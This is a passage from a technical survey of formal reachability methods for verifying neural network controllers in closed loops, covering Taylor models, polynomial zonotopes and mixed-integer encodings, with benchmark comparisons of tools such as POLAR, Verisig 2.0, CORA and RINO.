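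In *RINO*, Goubault and Putot found similar results when they compared ReachNN* with their own tool, which propagates zonotopes through smooth controllers. ReachNN* ran out of memory on the four-state TORA cart and timed out on the six-state cruise-control problem. On the smaller systems it took 9 to 215 times as long as RINO, and most of its enclosures were wider. The tests ran on a laptop without GPU support, the main advantage of ReachNN*, so the ratios overstate how much slower it would be on suitable hardware.

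### What later methods kept

*Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) bounds an entire tanh network at once without a grid. It computes the bounds from the network's derivatives and splits the input box where they are too loose. The tests include a six-input controller trained to steer toward the origin while avoiding two spherical obstacles. Using second derivatives substantially reduced the number of splits, because their advantage grows as the boxes shrink.

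Lipschitz constants can also be used to certify a controller during its design. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) uses one to guarantee that a network stays within a prescribed error of the predictive controller it imitates. The predictive controller's safety and stability guarantees can then carry over to the network. ReachNN instead approximates the network itself.

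*BernBRS* (2026) studies networks whose activation functions are Bernstein polynomials, so a tool does not need to approximate the activation functions. Each polynomial's smallest and largest coefficients bound its value over an interval. When the interval shrinks, the new coefficients are weighted averages of the old ones, so the bounds never loosen.

Most successors keep the polynomial and its error interval but no longer fit them to the whole network. An activation function has only one input, however many state variables the plant has, so a Bernstein polynomial for a single neuron needs only a one-dimensional grid. POLAR and its successor, *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues), therefore build the controller's polynomial layer by layer.

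## Taylor models passed through the controller layer by layer

Layer-by-layer methods approximate the controller's activation functions one at a time and combine the results with Taylor-model arithmetic. As in the end-to-end approach, the result is a polynomial with an error interval.

### The common algorithm

At the start of a control period, the tool has a Taylor model p(x₀) + I for each state variable, where x₀ is the state in which the whole run began. It then processes each layer of the controller as follows:

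1. Multiply the vector of Taylor models by the layer's weights and add the biases.
2. Bound the range [l, u] of each neuron's input.
3. Approximate the activation function on [l, u] by a polynomial of order k and bound the error with an interval.
4. Substitute the input's Taylor model into this polynomial and move all terms above order k into the remainder.

Without the truncation in step 4, three layers of cubic approximations would produce polynomials of degree 27. The Taylor models' only variables are the initial states, so the number of variables depends on the plant, not the network. With 12 states and order 4, a neuron's polynomial has at most 1,820 terms, regardless of the layer's width. Verisig's original encoding, by contrast, added two variables for every neuron.

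An example is the two-neuron controller κ(x) = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x) with x ∈ [−1, 1]. On this interval, the Bernstein polynomial of order 2 gives ReLU(z) ∈ (1 + z)²/4 + [−0.25, 0]. When we apply this bound to both neurons and subtract, the quadratic terms cancel, leaving κ(x) ∈ −x ± 0.25. The plant x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.5κ(x(k)) therefore takes x₀ to 0.5x₀ ± 0.125, which lies within ±0.625, compared with ±0.75 for the zonotope band.

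Huang and colleagues prove that such an enclosure holds separately for every starting state. In the example, the enclosure for x₀ = 0.8 runs from 0.275 to 0.525, which contains the true next state, 0.4.

The remainder is not linked to x₀ in this way, and over many periods it can outgrow the polynomial part. Suppose that the network analysis adds no further error after the first period. The polynomial part still halves in every period. But the remainder now enters both x and κ(x), and interval arithmetic adds the two contributions even though they actually partly cancel. The remainder therefore grows by a factor of 1.5 per period, as the interval enclosure did in the first section. The methods below differ mainly in how they slow this growth.

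### Verisig 2.0

In 2020, the Verisig group began to replace the integration of artificial differential equations. *Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers* approximated the sigmoid by a Taylor series with a worst-case error bound. *Verisig 2.0* (2021), by Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, kept this approximation and added two techniques from the analysis of differential equations. The tool expands each sigmoid or tanh around the midpoint of the neuron's input range and bounds the error with Taylor's theorem. It cannot process ReLU, which has no derivative at zero.

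Preconditioning addresses the wrapping effect inside the network. When the tool substitutes a Taylor model into a quadratic or cubic polynomial, the incoming remainder is multiplied by the range of the model's polynomial part, and interval arithmetic overestimates that range if the set lies at an angle to the axes. The tool first rescales the variables y to run from −1 to 1, which makes the linear terms the main influence on the set's shape. It then factors the matrix M of linear coefficients into M = QR, where Q only rotates or reflects and R is upper triangular. With c for the constant terms, N for the higher-order terms and I for the remainder, this splits the layer's input into two models:

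- an inner model w = Ry + QᵀN(y) + QᵀI, which describes the set in rotated coordinates
- an outer model c + Qw, which turns it back and has no remainder.

Verisig 2.0 applies the activation polynomials to the outer Taylor model and then substitutes the inner one. It merges the two models after every layer, whereas Flow* keeps them separate when analyzing the plant. Ivanov and colleagues explain that the inner model contains most of the variation, so without merging, preconditioning would help little after the first layer.

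In long runs the remainder still becomes large, so the tool uses shrink wrapping, which replaces the Taylor model with a slightly larger one that has no remainder. Ordinary polynomial arithmetic can then track the whole set again. Earlier versions of the technique preserve the set's linear shape, but Ivanov and colleagues found in initial experiments that a box, c + diag(q)y with fresh variables y, was no less precise. They make the replacement when the remainder exceeds both 10⁻⁶ and 1% of the model's total range.

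In the two-neuron loop, with the same assumption that the network analysis adds no error after the first period, one replacement is enough to stop the growth:

| Control periods | True set | Remainder kept | Box substituted after period 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.5 | ±0.625 | ±0.625 |
| 2 | ±0.25 | ±0.438 | ±0.313 |
| 4 | ±0.063 | ±0.484 | ±0.078 |
| 6 | ±0.016 | ±0.965 | ±0.020 |

This example has one state variable, so the box fits perfectly. With several variables, the box discards the relationships between them. In every case, the new model depends on y instead of x₀. The tool therefore makes the exchange only once the remainder becomes significant.

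Ivanov and colleagues tested 17 combinations of plant and controller. Verisig 2.0 verified 16 of them, and the older Verisig verified 11. The largest speedup they report over Verisig is 21-fold, on a three-state system with 300 sigmoid neurons, but Verisig 2.0 ran on 40 processor cores and Verisig on one. On a single core, Verisig 2.0 took 196 seconds and Verisig took 1,063, so the method itself accounts for a factor of about five. The single-core speedup was larger on a model racing car, where Verisig 2.0 took 3,654 seconds and Verisig took 52,021. That car's controller reads 21 distances from a laser scanner, too many inputs for a sampling grid.

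Wide networks remained difficult. On Mountain Car, widening the controller's layers from 16 to 200 neurons raised the running time on 40 cores from 48 to 1,241 seconds and made the remainder grow much faster.

### Choosing a polynomial for each neuron

POLAR accepts any continuous activation function because it can use Bernstein polynomials as well as Taylor polynomials. For a general function, it bounds the Bernstein error by sampling, as ReachNN does, but it samples along only one dimension. For ReLU, the bound follows from convexity and needs no samples.

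Let p be the Bernstein polynomial of ReLU on [l, u], with l < 0 < u. Its value at z is a weighted average of ReLU's values at the nodes, and the same weights average the nodes themselves to z. For a convex function, the average of the values is never less than the value at the average, so p(z) ≥ ReLU(z). The polynomial is also convex, with a slope of at least 0 at l and at most 1 at u, so its slope stays between 0 and 1 throughout. To the left of zero ReLU is flat, and the gap p − ReLU can only widen toward zero. To the right ReLU has slope 1, and the gap can only narrow. The largest gap is therefore p(0), and

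ReLU(z) ∈ p(z) − p(0)/2 ± p(0)/2.

At order 2 on [−1, 1], this interval is 0.25 wide. Sampling at 200 points gives ±0.258, which is about twice as wide. At order 1, p is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u) and p(0) equals −ul/(u − l), so the rule reproduces the zonotope band. Higher orders narrow the band by bending it along the kink.

Sigmoid and tanh neurons allow a choice between the two kinds of polynomial, and the one with the smaller error is not always better. Huang and colleagues give two cubic enclosures of the sigmoid near zero:

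- 0.5 + 0.25x − 0.02083x³, with an error interval 0.00027 wide
- 0.5 + 0.24855x − 0.004583x³, with an error interval 0.00048 wide.

They substitute the Taylor model x ∈ 0.1y − 0.1y² ± 0.1, with y in [−1, 1], and truncate at order 3. The polynomial with the narrower error interval then produces the wider remainder, because its larger coefficients multiply the incoming ±0.1. This widens the remainder more than the better fit narrows it, since the incoming remainder is hundreds of times as wide as either error interval.

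Huang and colleagues report remainders of about ±0.047 and ±0.025. The standard multiplication rule gives about ±0.0256 and ±0.0252 for the same numbers. The second remainder is still smaller, but by less than 2%, so the example proves that the choice can go wrong but not that it often matters. POLAR avoids the problem by computing both versions for each neuron and keeping the one with the smaller remainder after the substitution.

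### Symbolic remainders

Enclosing the remainder in a box after every layer causes wrapping, just as boxing a rotating square does. POLAR delays the boxing with a technique that Chen and Sankaranarayanan developed in 2016 for differential equations.

Let D₁ be the diagonal matrix that holds the linear coefficient of each activation polynomial in layer 1, and let the layer's input be p₁(x₀) + I₁. In the substitution, the remainder I₁ passes through the linear terms as D₁W₁I₁ and also enters the higher-order terms. POLAR evaluates the higher-order part as an interval and combines it with the activation errors into J₁. It leaves the linear part as an unevaluated product, so the output of layer 1 is

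q₁(x₀) + J₁ + D₁W₁·I₁.

Layer 2 treats both J₁ and I₁ in the same way:

q₂(x₀) + J₂ + D₂W₂·J₁ + (D₂W₂D₁W₁)·I₁.

The tool multiplies the matrices first and applies their product to I₁ once. Ordinary Taylor-model arithmetic would enclose D₁W₁I₁ in a box, multiply that box by D₂W₂ and box the result again. Suppose the linear part of each layer maps (a, b) to ((a + b)/2, (a − b)/2), and both entries of I₁ are ±0.1. Boxing after each layer gives ±0.1 for both outputs. Applying the two maps in succession turns (a, b) into (a/2, b/2), so the symbolic version gives the exact bound of ±0.05.

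POLAR stores one matrix and one interval vector per layer, and the time for this bookkeeping grows with the square of the number of layers. At the end of the network, it converts all the products into an ordinary interval. The technique therefore prevents wrapping between layers but loses the link between the remainder in the control input and the remainder in the state. Losing this link caused the growth by 1.5 in the two-neuron loop.

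### Which technique matters on a quadrotor

Huang and colleagues tested a quadrotor with and without each of the two techniques. The quadrotor has 12 state variables and a controller with three layers of 64 sigmoid neurons. Its altitude must lie between 0.94 and 1.06 after 50 control periods. The three position coordinates and three velocities start within a given radius of zero, and the other six variables start at zero. The table shows the width of the altitude's remainder at the end, in thousandths.

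| Radius | Order | Taylor only | With Bernstein choice | With symbolic remainders | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | Failed | 10 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 9.0 | 7.8 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| 0.4 | 4 | Failed | Failed | Failed | 37 |

Symbolic remainders account for most of the improvement. At radius 0.2 and order 4, they cut the width by more than 80%, while the Bernstein choice alone cut it by 6%. They also saved time, because tighter sets make the later periods easier to analyze. With these settings, the analysis took 761 seconds with Taylor polynomials only and 396 seconds with both techniques.

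At radius 0.4, only order 4 with both techniques completed all 50 periods, in 1,271 seconds. POLAR selected the Bernstein polynomial for only 3.25% of the 9,600 activation functions it processed in this run, but it failed without them. It usually selects Taylor polynomials because their error bounds are tighter on narrow input ranges, while Bernstein polynomials help where the sets have become wide. The successful run was probably close to the method's limit. Doubling the radius from 0.2 to 0.4 made the remainder about 46 times as wide, and its width of 0.037 was almost a third of the width of the target range.

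Verisig 2.0 needed more than five hours for the first three periods of the same problem. In the fourth, the remainders of the controller's outputs reached 10¹⁵. Its remainders also exploded within a few periods on the six-state attitude-control problem. The gap was smaller where both tools succeeded. On cruise control, POLAR took 312 seconds and Verisig 2.0 took 5,045, each on one core. Since Verisig 2.0 has preconditioning and shrink wrapping, these results suggest that neither compensates for boxing the remainder in every layer of a wide network. But the tools differ in other ways, and Huang and colleagues did not test preconditioning within POLAR.

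### POLAR-Express and six other tools

POLAR-Express adds parallel computation and the convexity rule for ReLU, which the group first used in its 2022 competition entry. It also introduces no error at neurons whose input has a fixed sign. On a three-state system with 300 ReLU neurons, Wang and colleagues measured 1.8 seconds with the new rule and 7.1 seconds with the earlier version of POLAR, which also produced wider sets.

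The neurons in a layer do not depend on each other, so the tool can distribute them over several threads. Using 12 threads cut the network part of the quadrotor analysis from 809 to 317 seconds, while the plant part stayed at about 200 seconds. On small controllers, starting the threads takes longer than the analysis. One two-state problem took 0.17 seconds on one thread and 0.62 seconds on 12.

Wang and colleagues then compared POLAR-Express with six other tools on 29 combinations of plant and controller. A combination counts as settled here if the tool proved or disproved that the system reaches its target or stays safe. The totals leave out combinations to which a tool does not apply, such as those with ReLU controllers for Verisig 2.0 and RINO.

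| Tool | Settled | Cruise control (s) | Attitude control (s) | Quadrotor (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POLAR-Express, 12 threads | 29 of 29 | 2.8 | 8.6 | 529 |
| CORA | 25 of 28 | 3.7 | 1.9 | Unknown |
| JuliaReach | 18 of 28 | Unknown | 19.9 | Unknown |
| Verisig 2.0 | 13 of 17 | 1,980 | Unknown | Unknown |
| RINO | 12 of 17 | 10.1 | 121 | Crashed |
| α,β-CROWN with Flow* | 2 of 29 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
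| NNV | 0 of 29 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

For a quadrotor whose controller switches between fixed commands, POLAR-Express took 13 seconds and Verisig 2.0 took 961 seconds. The combination of Flow* and α,β-CROWN, a fast network verifier, returned "unknown" after three hours.

The last two rows of the table support the argument for function enclosures. α,β-CROWN bounds a network's output quickly and tightly, but when combined with Flow* it passed on only the output range. The resulting sets grew, which also slowed the plant analysis. CORA's results count against the argument if one accepts Wang and colleagues' classification of CORA as a pure range method. It settled almost as many problems as POLAR-Express and was more than four times as fast on attitude control. But the classification seems too strict, because CORA's polynomial zonotopes can keep factors that the state and the control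 input share, even though those factors are not the variables of the initial state.

The times should be treated with some caution, partly because Wang and colleagues tuned every tool's settings and know their own tool best. They also timed JuliaReach on its first run, which in Julia normally includes compilation, and nearly all its times fell between 17 and 20 seconds whatever the problem. An early draft of the comparison contained unsound CORA results, in which simulated trajectories left the computed sets. CORA's developers confirmed a bug, and the table shows the results after it was fixed.

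POLAR's running time depends heavily on the settings and the implementation. For controllers without ReLU, single-threaded POLAR-Express uses the same algorithm as POLAR, but it took 4.5 seconds on cruise control, where Huang and colleagues had reported 312 seconds for POLAR on a similar processor. This difference is larger than most of the gaps between competing tools.

### RINO and the mean-value theorem

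RINO also tracks dependencies through every layer, but it bounds slopes instead of building high-order polynomials. By the mean-value theorem, a differentiable function on a box X with center c satisfies

f(x) ∈ f(c) + ∇f(X)·(x − c),

where ∇f(X) encloses the derivatives over the whole box. RINO applies this to the closed-loop system's solution as a function of the initial state. Goubault and Putot represent the values and the derivatives by zonotopes and pass both through the controller. For the plant, they expand the solution in powers of time. The same set representation thus serves the whole loop, and the tool does not have to convert anything between network and plant.

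The derivatives also yield an inner approximation, a set that contains only reachable values. For example, the slope of tanh on [0.4, 0.6] lies between 0.711 and 0.856, and its value at the center is 0.462. From the center to either endpoint, the output changes by at least 0.1 × 0.711 and at most 0.1 × 0.856. The true range, [0.380, 0.537], therefore contains the inner approximation [0.391, 0.533] and lies inside the outer approximation [0.377, 0.548].

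An inner approximation can prove that a system is unsafe. In one of Goubault and Putot's examples, x₁ must not exceed 1. The over-approximation crosses this limit, which alone would leave the result "unknown", but the inner approximation crosses it too, so some trajectory violates the requirement. Inner approximations are fragile, however. For the TORA cart, RINO's inner sets for two of the four variables were empty at the end of the run. Joint inner sets for several variables are even harder to compute, because the reachable states often collapse toward a thin curve that leaves little room for a set inside.

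In Goubault and Putot's tests, Verisig 2.0 took between 39 and 501 times as long as RINO, and on most problems the two tools' final sets had similar widths. In a direct test by Wang and colleagues, RINO took 1.0 seconds and single-threaded POLAR-Express took 1.1. This does not support Goubault and Putot's inference, from published times for the same example, that RINO was almost certainly much faster than POLAR. On larger plants POLAR-Express was faster, as the attitude-control times show. A linear expression with uncertain slopes requires little computation for small sets, but the uncertainty in the slopes grows with the size of the set. RINO also has no rule for ReLU, and Goubault and Putot expect that adding one would loosen the enclosures.

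### Fixed-size models for graphics processors

Graphics processors work fastest on arrays of constant size, so polynomials whose number of terms changes from step to step are better suited to ordinary processors. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers* (2026) therefore restricts each Taylor model to a constant term, linear terms and, optionally, products of the linear terms with a variable τ. For a 12-state plant, each state variable then has at most 25 coefficients, while a full polynomial of order 4 in the state and time has up to 2,380. The method uses CROWN to bound the controller and computes a Taylor-model flowpipe for the plant with the control input held constant.

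The restriction removes much of what distinguishes POLAR from zonotope methods, since all nonlinear dependence on the initial state has to go into the remainder. In return, the tool can analyze many small sets in parallel, and the dependence is nearly linear over a small set, so little is lost. The computation is also differentiable, so an optimizer can use the bounds while it trains a controller or plans a trajectory.

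## Polynomial zonotopes for both controller and plant

A Taylor model stores its error in an interval that does not depend on the state, and over many control periods this interval can become larger than the polynomial part. Polynomial zonotopes give each error its own factor and keep that factor through later calculations. CORA uses them for both the controller and the plant, so it never has to convert between set types.

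### The representation

A polynomial zonotope has a center c, dependent generators g₁, …, gₕ and independent generators r₁, …, r_q:

P = {c + Σᵢ (α₁^(E₁ᵢ) · … · αₚ^(Eₚᵢ)) gᵢ + Σⱼ βⱼrⱼ : every αₖ and βⱼ lies in [−1, 1]}.

The exponents Eₖᵢ are whole numbers. A dependent factor αₖ may appear in several generators and be raised to a power, while an independent factor βⱼ multiplies a single generator. Without products or powers of the factors, the set is an ordinary zonotope.

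For example, suppose a polynomial zonotope has center (0, 0), dependent generators (1, 0) with factor α and (0, 1) with factor α², and independent generator (0, 0.1). It consists of the points (α, α² + 0.1β), which form a band of height 0.2 and area 0.4 around a parabola. If a tool replaces α² with a new factor that varies freely between 0 and 1, the band becomes a box with area 2.4.

Affine maps of polynomial zonotopes can be computed exactly. Polynomial maps can too if all factors are dependent, because substituting one polynomial into another gives a polynomial. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) gives up a little precision on the independent factors to save computation. For example, if x = α + β, where α is dependent and β is independent, then x² = α² + 2αβ + β². The method keeps α² but replaces αβ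 with a new factor β′ and β² with 0.5 + 0.5β″. The result is a valid enclosure, but β′ and β″ vary independently of α and β.

Finding the exact range of a polynomial zonotope takes too much computation to do for every neuron. CORA instead estimates the range by treating each product of factors as independent of the others. Ladner and Althoff (2023), in *Automatic Abstraction Refinement in Neural Network Verification using Sensitivity Analysis*, give the example α₁ − α₁α₂², which lies in [−1, 1] but has an estimated range of [−2, 2]. Combining quantities before bounding them therefore helps. For example, the outputs 1 + α and α have overlapping ranges, [0, 2] and [−1, 1], but their difference is always 1.

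### Linking the state and the control input

At the start of each control period, CORA stacks the state set and the control set into one polynomial zonotope, keeping the factors they share, and begins the plant analysis from it.

The loop x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.5κ(x(k)), whose two-neuron controller computes κ(x) = −x, shows the effect. In the first period, one of CORA's quadratic approximations gives the same enclosure of ReLU as the Bernstein polynomial of order 2, so the next state again lies within ±0.625. CORA stores the initial state as x = α and the next state as 0.5α + 0.125β.

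The results differ from the second period on. The controller receives 0.5α + 0.125β and returns −0.5α − 0.125β plus a new error, so half of the old error cancels in the plant equation. If the old error were stored as an interval remainder, it would grow by half instead.

| Control periods | True set | Taylor model, interval remainder | Polynomial zonotope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.5 | ±0.625 | ±0.625 |
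| 2 | ±0.25 | ±0.438 | ±0.391 |
| 4 | ±0.063 | ±0.484 | ±0.153 |
| 6 | ±0.016 | ±0.965 | ±0.060 |

The values in the Taylor model column are calculated on the assumption that the network analysis adds no error after the first period. The values in the polynomial zonotope column still shrink, even though they include a new error in every period.

Shared factors also help when a tool divides a control period into shorter steps, because the same held input enters every step. Trapiello and colleagues illustrate this with x(1) = −x(0) + u and x(2) = −x(1) + u, where x(0) and u lie in [−1, 1]. The input cancels, so x(2) = x(0), which lies in [−1, 1]. A tool that computes each step from ranges alone gets [−3, 3] for x(2).

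### How CORA processes a neuron

CORA computes the weighted sums of a layer exactly and then approximates each neuron:

1. Bound the neuron's input by an interval [l, u].
2. Fit a polynomial to the activation function on [l, u].
3. Bound the difference between the polynomial and the activation function.
4. Evaluate the polynomial on the input set.
5. Shift the result by the midpoint of the error interval and add a generator for half its width.

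After the layer, CORA reduces the number of generators if necessary.

For a ReLU neuron whose input z ranges over [l, u] with l < 0 < u, CORA can use the quadratic u(z − l)²/(u − l)², which matches ReLU's value at both endpoints and its slope at l. It can also fit a quadratic to ten sample points by least squares. The error bound is exact, because the difference between ReLU and a quadratic has its extremes at l, 0, u or a point where its slope is zero.

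CORA approximates sigmoid and tanh with either a least-squares fit or a Taylor expansion around the midpoint. It bounds the error using samples and a limit on the slopes, as ReachNN does. In Kochdumper and colleagues' experiments, this method added a margin of 0.001 to each side of the error interval. This margin is small for a wide set but can exceed the actual approximation error for a narrow one.

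A quadratic enclosure can be tighter than the triangle used with star sets, because it does not have to be convex. For inputs in [−1, 2], Trapiello and colleagues use

ReLU(z) ∈ 0.25z² + 0.5z + 0.125 ± 0.125.

This curved band has an area of 0.75, compared with 1 for the triangle and 2 for the zonotope band. The quadratic's error is provably at most 3/8 of the zonotope band's when |l| and u differ by no more than a factor of two. When they differ by more, ReLU is closer to a straight line over the interval, so a quadratic offers less improvement.

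An approximation with a wider error interval can give a tighter result for the whole network. On [−1, 1], the least-squares quadratic's error interval is about half as wide as that of CORA's formula, yet Kochdumper and colleagues usually obtained tighter network outputs with the formula. One possible reason is that the formula's smaller quadratic coefficient amplifies errors from earlier layers less.

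### The original experiments

Kochdumper and colleagues first tested networks without a plant. On small random networks, the computed sets followed the curved shape of the true outputs more closely than zonotopes, star sets or Taylor models did. They also selected five network-property pairs from ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark. CORA verified each in 0.16 to 0.43 seconds. It used quadratics in two layers and linear functions in the rest, and it split the input set. CORA was the fastest tool on one of the five pairs, but the verifier nnenum was faster on the other four, taking 0.05 to 0.08 seconds.

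The advantage was larger in control loops. The table gives times in seconds for some of the benchmarks.

| Plant and controller | CORA | Other tools |
|---|---|---|
| TORA, ReLU | 13 | Sherlock 30, JuliaReach 2,040 |
| TORA, sigmoid | 1 | Verisig 2.0 83, ReachNN* 13,402 |
| Cruise control, ReLU | 2 | JuliaReach 1, Sherlock 4 |
| Cruise control, tanh | 2 | POLAR 312, Verisig 2.0 1,512 |
| Unicycle, ReLU | 3 | JuliaReach 93, Sherlock 526 |
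| Airplane with 12 states, ReLU | 7 | JuliaReach 29, Sherlock failed |

CORA also failed on a two-state system with a tanh controller that POLAR verified in 3 seconds. The times for the other tools come from earlier publications, in which each tool's developers had tuned its settings but used different computers. Part of the speed gap between CORA and POLAR came from POLAR's implementation, since POLAR-Express was slightly faster than CORA on cruise control in Wang and colleagues' later comparison.

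It is also unclear how much of the advantage comes from curved sets. Trapiello and colleagues kept shared factors throughout the loop but used only linear functions, and still verified discrete-time versions of TORA, the unicycle and cruise control without splitting the initial set. TORA took 1.5 seconds for 20,000 steps. These results suggest that the links between state and control input matter more than curvature on these benchmarks. On a double pendulum with a larger initial set, errors accumulated until the linear version could neither prove nor disprove the property.

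### Raising the polynomial order where it matters

Higher-order polynomials fit an activation function better but produce many more generators. A set with 100 generators grows to 10,300 at order 2 and about a million at order 3, before duplicates are merged. Ladner and Althoff therefore start with linear functions everywhere and raise the order only where this is likely to tighten the output set.

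To choose where, the algorithm scores each neuron by multiplying its approximation error by its sensitivity, which measures how strongly a small change in the neuron's input affects the network's outputs. It calculates the sensitivity from the derivatives along all paths from the neuron to the outputs, evaluated at a random point in the input set.

The algorithm can refine only the highest-scoring neurons in a layer or the whole layer. Refining the whole layer usually worked better, because the highest polynomial order in a layer determines its number of generators. Once one neuron uses a quadratic, the others can too without adding generators. The algorithm then recomputes the output set and repeats until it proves the property or reaches an iteration limit. It keeps the tightest input bounds found so far for each neuron. It also stores approximation errors as dependent generators, so later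 polynomials can preserve products that contain these errors.

Ladner and Althoff used random sigmoid networks to compare six ways of choosing where to refine. On networks with four to eight activation layers, choosing by error times sensitivity gave the smallest output set in 46 of 50 cases. On networks with only two activation layers, it did so in one of ten cases, and choosing by error alone did better.

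They also took ten images of handwritten digits that the linear version could verify and increased the allowed pixel changes until it no longer could. Refinement then verified all ten, in 48 seconds on average. Because they chose the changes to make the linear version fail, this test shows that refinement can help but not how often it is needed.

In a control loop, the algorithm chooses the orders once and reuses them in every period. On the 12-state quadrotor, the linear version returned "unknown" after 15 seconds because its enclosure became too large. Raising the order in the first activation layer was enough to verify the property in 296 seconds, while POLAR took 1,533 seconds. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, however, CORA returned "unknown" on the quadrotor, so its success may depend on the settings. Sasaki and colleagues report that CORA still used this refinement method in the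 2026 competition.

### Taylor or Chebyshev polynomials

Xie and Alanwar show that the limited convergence range of Taylor series, which affects some plants, also affects sigmoid and tanh neurons with wide input ranges. The sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is smooth for real numbers but has poles, points where it becomes infinite, where e⁻ᶻ = −1, at the complex numbers ±iπ, ±3iπ and so on. A Taylor series converges only within the distance from its centre to the nearest pole. For the sigmoid around a real number m, this distance is √(m² + π²), so it is smallest at m = 0, where it equals π and the sigmoid is steepest. For tanh around 0, the distance is π/2.

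A Chebyshev approximation converges if the function has no poles in some ellipse around the interval, however thin, whereas a Taylor series needs a pole-free disc that covers the interval.

Xie and Alanwar's theorem concerns an interval of half-width w whose midpoint is at distance d from the nearest poles. It assumes that these are a pair of simple poles off the real axis and that all others are farther away than w. For an error tolerance ε below 1:

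- At high degrees N, a Taylor polynomial can meet the tolerance only if w is at most about d·ε^(1/N). This limit approaches d as N increases. If w exceeds d, the error grows exponentially with the degree.
- A Chebyshev polynomial can meet the tolerance for every w if its degree is high enough. Its error is at most 4M/((ρ − 1)ρᴺ), where ρ > 1 sets the size of a pole-free ellipse and M bounds the function's magnitude there. For wide intervals, the required degree grows roughly in proportion to w/d.

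For the sigmoid on [−4, 4], which extends beyond the limit of π, the largest errors are:

| Degree | Taylor | Bernstein | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.092 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.059 | 0.0018 |
| 32 | 700 | 0.019 | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ |

Xie and Alanwar also measured the half-width of the largest interval around 0 on which each method could guarantee an error below 10⁻⁶. At degree 32, it was about 2.1 for Taylor and 5.1 for Chebyshev. The Taylor half-width was within 2% of the theorem's prediction, and the Chebyshev half-width passed π at about degree 20.

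The improvement was much smaller in closed loops. At degree 4, Chebyshev polynomials proved the required properties of two oscillators where Taylor enclosures could not. One oscillator's damping contained 1/(1 + x²), and the other's was controlled by a steep sigmoid. Both had to stay within ±3.2 for 100 steps and end within ±0.5, but the Taylor enclosures failed at steps 17 and 21. Neither system has a neural network controller. Across these two families of systems, the largest initial sets that the Chebyshev version could handle were only 9% to 22% wider than those the Taylor version could handle.

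Xie and Alanwar tested TORA with neural controllers, enlarging the initial set until each method failed. The Chebyshev version handled a set 1.34 times as wide as the other version could with the sigmoid controller, and 1.67 times as wide with the tanh controller. These sets were at least 76 times as wide as the benchmark's initial set. When the initial sets were kept at their published sizes, both versions proved the property on the TORA, cruise-control and ReachNN problems they tested, and their results agreed to eight digits.

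The choice also matters little in some cases other than polynomial plants. Chebyshev polynomials allow sets at most about twice as wide for sine, cosine and the exponential function, which have no poles. They gave no benefit for ReLU controllers, because the difficulty with ReLU is its kink, not a pole.

The result matters less for CORA's controller analysis than for methods that expand activation functions around a point, such as Verisig 2.0, because CORA's least-squares option fits the whole interval. Kochdumper and colleagues found this option usually tighter than a Taylor expansion for sigmoid and tanh. CORA's plant analysis does use Taylor expansions, so the change could help with rational terms in the dynamics.

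### The growing number of generators

The quadrotor's controller has 192 sigmoid neurons, and each one adds an error generator in every control period. After one period, the 12 initial-state factors and 192 error factors can form 21,114 terms of degree one or two. Over 50 periods, the controller adds 9,600 error generators, so CORA has to reduce the set repeatedly.

Higher orders require reducing the sets to fewer generators. With a limit of one million generators, Ladner and Althoff's rule allows about 1,000 before a quadratic layer but only 16 before a layer of order 5. They prove that refinement converges to the exact output set if the order, the number of generators and the sampling precision can all increase without limit. In their tests on random networks with a fixed limit on generators, raising the order eventually made the sets grow drastically.

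Reduction discards dependency, as it does for ordinary zonotopes. Suppose that, in the second period of the two-neuron loop, CORA encloses the error terms in a box before the plant step. The error in the control input then no longer cancels part of the error in the state, so the next enclosure is ±0.516 instead of ±0.391.

Xie and Alanwar found that this kind of loss limited their closed-loop results more than the polynomials did. Their method puts the remaining error into a new box at every step. On the oscillator with sigmoid damping, the true set stayed less than 1 wide and eventually shrank to a point, but at high degrees both the Taylor and Chebyshev enclosures exploded once the box was about 1 wide. They expect carrying the error in rotated coordinates to remove this limit but have not yet tested this.

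## Bounding the loop with linear, mixed-integer and semidefinite programs

The methods so far push a set through the controller and the plant. Another approach is to describe the network by constraints on variables and use an optimization solver to find the largest and smallest outputs that satisfy them. *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks* (2020) formulates this problem, known as output range analysis, as one maximization and one minimization for each output.

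The output range doesn't capture how the controller's output depends on the state, but the same constraints can bound the next state directly. For a linear plant, the solver maximizes a component of Ax + Bκ(x), in which both terms use the same unknown x. In the running example, maximizing x + 0.5κ(x) over [−1, 1] gives the exact bound of 0.5, compared with 1.5 from the output range.

### An exact encoding of ReLU

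Linear constraints alone cannot describe ReLU, because its graph has a kink. A binary variable a, which must be 0 or 1, solves this problem. For a neuron with input z in [l, u], where l < 0 < u, Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues (2025), in *Polyhedral Enclosures*, use these constraints on the output y:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ua, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

For z in [−1, 2], the last two constraints become y ≤ 2a and y ≤ z + 1 − a. If a = 1, then y ≤ z, which with y ≥ z gives y = z. The constraint y ≥ 0 then limits this case to z ≥ 0. If a = 0, then y ≤ 0, so y = 0, and y ≥ z limits this case to z ≤ 0. The two cases together give exactly the graph of ReLU. Neurons whose input has a fixed sign need no binary variable.

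The result is a mixed-integer linear program. The solver first lets every binary variable take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. In the example, some value of a then satisfies both upper limits if and only if y ≤ 2(z + 1)/3, which is the upper side of the triangle used with star sets. If the bound is too loose, the solver fixes one binary variable to 0 and then to 1, solves both cases, and continues splitting where necessary. It discards any case whose bound is no better than the best solution found so far.

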